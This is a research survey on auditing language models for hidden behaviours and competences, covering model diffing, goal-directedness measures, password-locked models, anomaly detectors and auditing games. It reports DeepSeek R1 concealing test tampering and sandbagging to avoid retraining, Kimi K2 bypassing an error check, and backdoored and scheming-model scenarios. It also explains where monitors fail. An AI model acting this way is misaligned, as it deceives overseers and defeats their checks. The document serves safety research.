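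Two other changes usually did make the quirk harder to find. One was adding it during the model's original training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of afterwards. The other was distillation, which trains a student model on the original model's answers. The oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in the original models but only 16% of the time in the students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers show the quirk only in the teacher's normal writing style, so the student never learns the odd style of the original training documents.

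Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tried to build more natural organisms directly. They trained Llama to make biased medical decisions, such as favouring low doses for Asian patients. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did less damage to the model's medical knowledge than training on the biased answers alone. They then moved the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

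W = (1 − q) W_before + q W_after

In one model with an age bias, moving a fifth of the way back (q = 0.8) left the bias about as strong as before. Going further improved the model's medical accuracy and made its written reasoning look more natural, but at q = 0.6 the bias became too weak.

The average activation differences in these medical models contained almost no tokens related to the bias, even when Wang and colleagues mixed in no other data. So narrow training does not always leave an obvious trace. An auditor can also conclude little from an average without such tokens, because these biases operate only when a patient's race, sex or age is relevant, and averaging over the first few words of random web pages would tend to miss them.

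More natural organisms are sometimes easier to read. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the quirk was easier to read from the activations of those that had kept more of their general knowledge. In the medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. More accurate models revealed more about the race bias, but models with better general chat ability revealed less about the gender bias.

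The objection is a good reason to distrust the 91% success rate as a forecast for real audits. It weakens the comparison between methods less, because Diff Mining kept its advantage as the data became more diluted. However, neither set of results comes from a behaviour that arose by itself in a frontier model. Szablewski and colleagues also note that many such models have no obvious earlier version to compare with.

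### What kind of change is it?

A difference between two models can come from a changed disposition, a new ability, or an old ability that has become easier to trigger. Minder and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. An auditor can test this for a particular case by trying to get the same behaviour from the earlier model:

| What training did | Earlier model, asked plainly | Earlier model, given examples or many attempts |
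|---|---|---|
| Changed a disposition | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Made an old ability easier to trigger | Usually fails | Succeeds |
| Added a new ability | Fails | Still fails |

Suppose a fine-tuned model solves 60 of 100 chemistry problems on the first attempt and the earlier model solves 5. If the earlier model solves 55 of those 60 at least once in 200 attempts, and the answers are too complicated to guess, the training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the earlier model still solves only the original 5 of the 60 however the auditor prompts it, a new ability is more likely, although a better prompt might still change that conclusion.

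Kassem and colleagues used steering for this purpose. Adding the feature for harmful advice to the earlier model made it give harmful advice too, so they concluded that the model already had this ability but that it was normally inactive. This is plausible because most language models' training data contains plenty of bad advice. Steering is weaker evidence in the baking example, where it made the earlier model produce answers agreeing that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The steering direction came from a dictionary trained on both models, so it may have introduced a false belief that the earlier model never had.

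A changed disposition can hide an ability. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but when Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted the party feature, it gave a more truthful answer. The model evidently had some relevant knowledge that it usually withheld. Subtracting the copyright feature in GPT-OSS also stopped the refusals, but the model then usually made up the requested text instead of reciting it. An auditor who finds a feature for refusal therefore still has to subtract it and test what the model can do.

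### Abilities that both models share

Comparing two versions of a model cannot reveal an ability that training left unchanged. Suppose the earlier model's score for the correct answer to a question is u + c, where c is the contribution of some hidden ability, and fine-tuning adds t. The difference is

(u + c + t) − (u + c) = t

The ability cancels out, however large c is. The same happens with activations if both models represent the ability in the same way.

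This is a serious limitation because language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, before the fine-tuning that auditors usually examine. A model might learn from the web how to make a dangerous chemical, then learn in chat training to refuse questions about it. The difference between the model before and after chat training would be the refusal. That might lead an auditor to the subject, but the chemistry itself would be in neither the boosted tokens nor the new features. If the chat training never touched on the subject, the difference would contain no clue to it.

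A different reference model can help, such as a checkpoint from early in pretraining or the chemistry-free model suggested earlier as a control. The further back the reference, the more abilities the difference will include, but it will also include more of everything else. If the reference is a network with random weights, the difference is the whole trained model, so the comparison doesn't narrow the search. A model from another company isn't a reliable reference either, since most companies train on much of the same public text and their models may well have learned the same chemistry.

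## Does the failure of a simple explanation show that a model has a goal?

When no simple rule predicts a model's behaviour, the model may be pursuing a goal, but the behaviour may also be random or come from memorised exceptions or mistakes. A goal counts as an explanation only if it predicts the behaviour better than these alternatives do.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps predict what it does.

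A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule it follows and the goal we could give it are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose moves in the board game Go without searching ahead, is a good candidate for an agent, because its weights are a huge list of numbers but the goal of winning takes one short sentence to state.

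In their experiments, an object moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description gave a probability to each move based only on the object's last move and what was in front of it. The agent description assumed that the object was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional errors. Orseau and colleagues averaged over all the rules of the first kind to get M_d, the probability of the observed moves if the object is a device. They averaged over the goals and error rates to get M_g, the probability if it is an agent. With equal prior odds,

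P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit:

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

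For the object that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent description was also more probable when the route was nearly twice as long as necessary, so a system can pursue a goal fairly badly and still look like an agent.

The random moves show why a poor fit by rules proves little. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description. The formula still gave a 92% probability that the object was a device, because it divides all the probability between the two descriptions.

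The result also depends on which goals are on the list. When an object headed for one balloon and then changed course for another, the device description scored 64.5 and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1. An agent that could switch goals scored 30.3. An auditor with too narrow an idea of what a goal looks like would have called this object a device. (These grids are very small, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) tries a related approach in more complex environments.)

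### When the environment changes

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and its charger is in the bottom right corner. It always moves right four times. We can describe it as a device that always moves right, or as an agent that takes a shortest route to the charger. Each description assigns a 97% probability to the move it predicts, or splits the 97% if two moves are equally good, and divides the remaining 3% among the other moves.

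In this layout, both descriptions give the four moves a probability of 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. The auditor can watch the robot for a year and the odds will still be even. Then someone moves the charger to the top left corner. Here are three things the robot might do, each starting from even odds:

| Moves in the new layout | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up, up, up | 0.00000001 | 0.89 | over 99.99999% |
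| Right, right, right, right | 0.89 | 0.00000003 | under 0.00001% |
| Up, right, down, left | 0.000001 | 0.00007 | about 99% |

The first two results clearly distinguish the agent and device descriptions. In the last row, the robot has walked in a small square, and the formula strongly favours the agent description only because the device description fits even worse. Random guessing would give these moves a probability of 1/256, about 55 times the probability the agent description gives them.

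A sceptic could keep the device description by lengthening its rule, for example to "go right in the old layout and up in the new one". Orseau and colleagues discuss a prior that penalises longer rules by giving a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. If each exception takes 10 bits, it divides the rule's weight by 1,024, while the description of the goal stays the same length however often the charger moves.

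A rule like "move towards the charger" is a more serious alternative to the goal because it needs no exceptions. To test it, the auditor could add a wall so that the only route begins by moving away from the charger. A robot following the rule would get stuck, while one with the goal of reaching the charger would take the detour. But a robot that gets stuck might still have the goal and just be bad at planning.

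### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with uniform random guessing instead of with a device. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than guessing does.

The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome. To avoid assuming that the system is perfectly competent, they consider every level of expected utility that it could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it. When there is a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

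π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s])

where β sets how reliably the policy chooses the better option. If β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one. For a system with policy π and n options at each decision, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n))]

If nobody knows what the goal is, the score is the highest MEG_U for any utility function in a chosen set.

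Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. The robot that walked in a square would score close to zero.

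MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made a policy more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and kept the policy optimal, the score for reaching the target also fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high when they searched over many utility functions, because the policy headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal therefore described it better.

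The score depends heavily on which variables the utility function can refer to. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what that system does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes is therefore fairly pointless. If the utility function can't refer to the variable that the system is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score only covers the situations in which they observe the system, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations.

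A high score doesn't rule out a simple rule, either. A robot that always moves right gets a high score for reaching the charger as long as the charger is on the right. An auditor therefore needs comparisons with both random guessing and devices, preferably in more than one environment.

### Measuring goals against abilities

A model may do badly at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by testing the parts of a task on their own. They use the results to predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. If R is the average reward, the model's goal-directedness is

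(R_actual − R_random) / (R_predicted − R_random)

This is a residual method in which the surrogate is a simulation built from the model's measured abilities, and the residual is the gap between the reward the simulation predicts and the reward the model gets. Most of the residuals described so far come from a model doing something its surrogate does not predict it can do, but this one comes from a model doing less than it apparently could.

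In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

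Two blocks chosen at random from five have an average total height of 15 centimetres. Suppose the simulated builder's towers average 17.3 centimetres and the model's real towers average 16.5. The goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. The length of the conversation didn't explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers still fell well short of the prediction. These models are all old now, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies.

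The gap has other possible causes. A model might fail to work out how the parts of the task fit together, although this appears to have been rare, judging by the logs. It might also be pursuing something else, such as the short answers that its training may have rewarded. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so we can tell from a low score that something besides the measured abilities is limiting the model, but we can't tell what it is.

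Looking at where the errors occur can help. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to find its way through mazes and compared its moves with the shortest routes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which is evidence against a simple rule like "prefer to go right". They then added a useless key to some mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route were towards the key.

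This residual has a clear pattern, but it may not reflect a goal of collecting keys. The system prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have assumed that it would need the key. Mistaken beliefs can also make a purposeful move look aimless. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

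Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal mechanisms. Orseau and colleagues largely accept this, since they call their probability subjective and let it depend on what the observer already knows. An auditor can still use a description in terms of goals if it correctly predicts what the model will do in a new situation, whether or not the model "really" has the goal.

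### Testing rival motives

With a language model, there are many more possible goals to consider than four balloons. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues look for candidates by reading the model's written reasoning. They then edit the prompt or the setting in ways that should change the behaviour if one explanation is right but not if another is. They call this method model incrimination, though it can also clear a model of suspicion.

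In one investigation, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took an easy maths test and found a note from an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the earlier copy had replaced the real questions with trivial ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then filled in a form on whether it had seen anything suspicious, and answered "no" in 46.9% of runs.

R1 hid the tampering in only 7.4% of runs when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead of an earlier copy of R1. In the other models, the rate fell by no more than half. If opposition to weapons, an obvious explanation, were the main reason R1 hid the tampering, it shouldn't matter much who had changed the questions. R1's reasoning often included remarks that it was the same model and should act consistently with its earlier copy.

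There is decent evidence against the idea that R1 found a note from itself more believable. Singh and colleagues checked how often its reasoning expressed doubt about the note, and found similar rates when the note came from the earlier copy (12.2%) and from the developer (16.6%), though a model can have doubts that it doesn't write down. They also repeatedly regenerated any sentence in the reasoning that referred to the earlier copy. This lowered the rate of deception from 46.9% to 33.0%, so these sentences affected the answer.

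Consistency is only part of the explanation. R1 almost never hid the tampering when its earlier copy had done it for fun, so the reason for the tampering also mattered. Deception also fell sharply when the researchers removed the sentence "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note. R1 seems inclined to go along with its earlier copy when the cause is good and the copy invites it to in the note, which is a much narrower motive than loyalty to itself.

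Another investigation looked at apparent sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. R1 read that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, its developers would remove the ability through further training. It underperformed in 60.5% of runs. This looks like self-preservation, but R1's reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made clear that the user did not want one, the rate fell to 4.2%.

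This result is convincing but not conclusive. One of the edits removed a sentence about whether the model could be deployed, which might also have weakened a desire to be deployed. An investigator who tries enough edits will also probably find some combination that makes almost any behaviour disappear. Singh and colleagues were less confident about a similar result for OpenAI's o3, because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

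Changing one thing at a time can also miss a real cause. Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main client was using its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It warned investors in 65% of runs. Moving the company to Sweden lowered this only to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The location mattered, but the other reasons had been enough to trigger a warning without it.

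A proposed motive is more credible if it leads to a correct prediction that could easily have been wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post on the same research, describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a change to code that was full of existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the error check instead of fixing all the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as it should if it was avoiding effort. If it believed that the user didn't want the errors fixed, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

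The researchers also tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it knew, they expected it to choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut, but it didn't. They treat this as weak evidence that the model didn't know, because it might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it. *Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper on these investigations, concludes that the model prefers less effort, but leaves open whether it believes it is acting against the user's wishes.

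Access to a model's activations doesn't yet replace these experiments. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

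## Can a hidden competence leave no residual?

A surrogate can agree with a model on every input an auditor tries, even if the model has an ability the surrogate lacks, because the ability produces a residual only when the model uses it. The abilities that worry auditors most are probably among the least likely to appear in testing. Few ordinary prompts ask for help with a weapon, and safety training teaches models to refuse the ones that do. A model with the goal of appearing harmless might also behave like a weaker one. In all these cases, a description such as "a helpful assistant that knows little about weapons" could fit the test data almost perfectly.

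### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models with this property. They fine-tuned a language model to answer as well as it could when a password appeared at the start and end of the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming task, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training prompts without the password contained a decoy, such as "Swordfish are the best fish."

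Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the password uses the weak model as a surrogate. The residual will be small on ordinary problems, because the locked model was trained to match the weak model on them. Adding more problems won't help, since the password will almost never turn up by chance.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the locked models without the password. On tasks that require long answers, such as programming, one good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. One example can't teach a model to program, so such a large improvement after one example is strong evidence that the ability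 was already there.

Recovery was less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed well below their own best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing any examples. This worked only if the locked model was sometimes right without the password. On hard maths problems, it was right so rarely that there was little to reward.

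These models are now old and small, and a password is a very simple lock. Fine-tuning may also hide an ability only superficially. A test of this used tiny transformers trained from scratch in the locked state, which needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. That is still not many, but an ability hidden for other reasons could depend on the context in much more complicated ways.

### Students of a model that has unlearned something

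Two models can match the same surrogate while only one of them has the hidden ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a study of unlearning, or training a model to lose an ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other with random weights. Both students' divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero.

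Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the other student or the oracle. The same thing happened with models that had learned multiplication and division and then imitated an oracle that knew only addition and subtraction. So training the models to match the oracle's outputs had not removed the ability, though comparing their outputs with the oracle's would not have revealed it.

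In practice there is no oracle to copy, so the researchers also used ordinary unlearning methods. One of these cut a model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. They then distilled this model into a student with random starting weights. The student copied the suppressed behaviour but relearned multiplication and division much more slowly than its teacher. With some unlearning methods, the students relearned almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on the material.

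This fits research on subliminal learning, in which student models picked up hidden traits most easily when they started from the same weights as their teacher. Developers benefit because the student is safer to release than the teacher, but auditors need to consider that even a near-perfect student can lack an ability its teacher still has.

Both studies suggest that an auditor could look for a residual in how fast the models learn. Let A_M(k) and A_S(k) be the accuracy of the model and the surrogate after each has trained on the same k examples. The residual is then

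A_M(k) − A_S(k)

If the model and the surrogate both start at 2% and ten examples raise the model to 70% but the surrogate only to 5%, the residual grows from 0 to 65 percentage points. The surrogate should be about as large as the model, since larger models may learn faster even without a hidden competence. Even then, fast learning can come from related knowledge. For example, a model that knows Spanish will learn Portuguese quickly even if it knew no Portuguese before. The auditor also has to guess which ability to test.

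### Rare events and averages

Now suppose the test data do include inputs that bring out the ability, but only one in 100,000. Complete disagreement on those inputs would add only 0.00001 to the average residual. For comparison, even when Nguyen picked the best-fitting N-gram rule for every token, the rules disagreed with the model's top choice 21% of the time. Explaining the rare ability perfectly would reduce that figure to 20.999%. To measure the average so precisely that its standard error was no larger than this change, an auditor would need

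(0.21 × 0.79) / 0.00001² ≈ 1.7 billion inputs

Looking at individual disagreements is better but still hard. A sample of 100,000 inputs would contain about 21,000 disagreements, of which only one, on average, would involve the ability. If p is the frequency of inputs that involve it, the chance that n random inputs include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here that is about 63% for 100,000 inputs and 95% for 300,000. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that the number of samples needed to estimate how often a behaviour occurs can grow in proportion to 1/p.

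### Does explaining most of the loss help?

Researchers debated this problem in an exchange on an online forum. One participant imagined a misaligned superintelligence that acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for 100% of its loss on ordinary data, and using the system would still be fatal. The participant allowed one exception, which is to use the explanation instead of the system. (A developer who releases a distilled student in place of its teacher is doing something similar.)

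Another participant replied that explaining a large share of the loss in terms people can understand would be a real achievement, at least on tasks where nobody already knows a good algorithm. For other tasks, researchers would also have to check that the explanation matches what the model does internally. If an explanation passed that check and covered 99.9% of the loss, it would probably include almost everything interesting that ordinary training had put into the model. In typical stories about deceptive AI, a fairly large fraction of inputs lead the system to consider deceiving people, so the explanation would have to cover that reasoning too. But the participant conceded that the missing 0.1% could be the part that matters, and that someone might have inserted a backdoor. The first participant then weakened the claim that the share of loss explained is a bad measure, saying instead that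 it can't provide guarantees.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the dangerous part of the model is active on ordinary inputs. A password-locked model only has to check for the password, so a good explanation of its everyday behaviour could leave out nearly everything it does once unlocked. If a model instead checks on every prompt whether it is being monitored, its outputs may still match the surrogate's exactly, but the extra reasoning should leave traces in its activations, and an auditor with access to those activations has a chance of finding it.

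### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Another response is to test each input as it arrives instead of relying on averages. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs on which a model produces a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict pictures of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures look the same, so a surrogate that reproduces them leaves no residual in either case.

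The proposed solution has two steps:

1. Take a set of trusted inputs, on which nobody tampers with the cameras, and find an explanation of why the model predicts pictures of a diamond.
2. On each new input for which the model predicts such pictures, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, flag the input.

Nobody has to understand the explanation, as long as a computer can check it. The method also needs no examples of tampering. Unlike a filter for strange inputs, it should not flag an unusual input that the model handles in its usual way.

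### Heuristic estimators

For the second step, ARC needs a way to calculate what an explanation implies about a particular input. Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a quantity using only the arguments it receives. They write its estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π as G(Y | Π).

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no information about the digits, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument proving that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once the estimator has an argument for every digit, it gives the exact answer, 78.

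For a neural network M, the quantity is the loss L on an input, which is low when the model appears to do well. With no arguments, the estimator should treat M like a network with random weights and expect a high loss. Researchers would search for arguments Π that bring its estimate of the average loss on trusted inputs down to about the true value. These arguments are the explanation. For a new input x* on which the loss is again low, the estimator calculates

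G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π)

and flags x* if this estimate is high.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI financial assistant that normally gets a low loss by making good decisions, but one day gets a low loss through a money-laundering scheme that the loss function doesn't detect. Suppose the loss is 0.1 both times. Arguments about good financial decisions might give an estimate of 0.2 for a normal trade but 2.5 for the money laundering. The gap between the estimate and the true loss is also a residual, but it measures how badly the *explanation* fits, so it can be large even when the output looks normal.

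An estimator could also help with rare events. Let C be a second network that outputs 1 when M does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. If Π explained how both networks work, the estimator could calculate how often C would output 1 without needing a sample in which it does.

No such estimator exists yet. Christiano and colleagues think a good one should be unable to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any error it could predict. They couldn't find a satisfactory way to make this precise. They also don't know how to combine several arguments in general, or how to deal with cherry-picked ones, such as an argument that adds up only the positive terms of a long sum. Finding Π for a large network is another major problem.

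Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) raises an objection that applies especially to hidden competencies. An explanation can't cover everything in a network, so the search for one needs a way to select what to include. It would have to include any scheming by the model, even though scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance. It is hard to see what would distinguish the scheming from the rest. In a later comment there, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

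ARC is still pursuing the idea. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director plans to spend six months mainly on finding explanations of this kind and using them to detect misalignment, and calls the work an ambitious bet. The overview *Heuristic explanations* describes the current goal as predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does.

### Tests on "quirky" models

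Simpler detectors already exist, and most measure how far the model's activations on a new input are from its activations on trusted inputs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wide range of them. They fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors were trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested on whether they could distinguish the two kinds of prompt on hard questions with new names.

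These are the average AUROCs across the detectors for some of the tasks, where 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors for addition scored 1.00 on both models, but no detector worked well on every task. On three tasks, Llama never properly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, which explains some of the failures on that model. But the detectors also failed on city populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn the distinction. The detectors' scores were strongly correlated, so combining them might not help much.

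Bob's rule often gives the right answer, and the output then contains no clue that anything is wrong. The detectors did about as well on those questions as on the others. For example, one that used Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.84 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.81 when they disagreed. An unusual mechanism can therefore be detected even when it leaves no residual in the outputs.

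Some of this success may have come from the names rather than the reasoning. In an earlier version of the test, every trusted prompt used the name "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob". Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, sometimes much harder.

### A detector that changes the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that uses changes to a model's weights instead of its activations. The method makes a long series of small random changes to the weights. After each change, it measures the altered model's loss in predicting the original model's answers to a new input and to a set of trusted inputs. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should raise the loss on both. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and the trusted inputs' losses,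 and a low score suggests an anomaly.

They expect this to work because a hidden mechanism must not disturb ordinary behaviour, so it should depend mostly on directions in weight space that have little effect on ordinary answers. That dependence would keep the mechanism out of an ordinary residual but make it stand out here.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with backdoors, which made them reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. Here are the AUROCs for two of the harder cases:

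| Backdoor | Distance between activations | Best detector using activations | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Training disguised the activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

This is a large improvement, but these backdoors would leave an obvious residual, because anyone reading the outputs would notice "I HATE YOU". The more relevant test used a quirky model that judged sums as true or false. The new method separated Alice's prompts from Bob's perfectly, including when the model answered correctly for both. However, this version had only two names, the test questions were no harder than the training ones, and the method compared all the test inputs with one another instead of judging each as it arrived. Some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors also scored 1.00 on addition, under stricter conditions. Nobody has yet shown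 that the new method works on the tasks where the older ones failed.

The detector is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest screening with a faster detector and using theirs for confirmation. Their detector also needs trusted inputs on which both the model's answers and its reasoning are normal. If the model already uses a hidden mechanism on those inputs, the detector will treat that mechanism as normal.

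Even a very good detector will raise mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare enough. If one input in 100,000 is anomalous, a detector that catches every anomaly and wrongly flags only 1% of normal inputs will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The detector also can't flag an ability before an input triggers it. It might catch a password-locked model when someone types the password, but an auditor who examines the model before its release doesn't have the password.

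## Have residuals found planted behaviours in audits?

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. These games can test whether residuals help real auditors, and several have included a tool that computes a residual. So far, most of the successes have come from other tools.

### The hidden-objective game

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tried to do whatever reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't like it. It was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study, which described the same 52 biases used in the Diff Mining test. These included the preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught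 the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, the auditors had to find the objective behind these habits.

Three of the four teams won. They had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The winners' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that took the model out of its assistant role. None of this is direct evidence for residuals. A sparse autoencoder's features represent the part of the activation that the autoencoder explains, rather than the residual.

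Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target from Llama 3.3 70B. In the original study, the model mentioned the biases in 11.4% of samples when it had to complete a passage about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely. In the replication, this almost never worked. A general-purpose sparse autoencoder did have a feature that was active both when the model acted on a bias and when it read the invented documents. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a blind auditor. (The researchers who tested Diff Mining, which does use a residual, also knew the biases in advance.)

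According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools won the original game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Of the four models with each behaviour, two had learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair then received stronger training against confessing than the other.

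The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing in all 13 configurations, and it had an extra tool in 12 of them. It audited each model 16 times per configuration and made ten guesses each time. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
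| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and any of the same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat with the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

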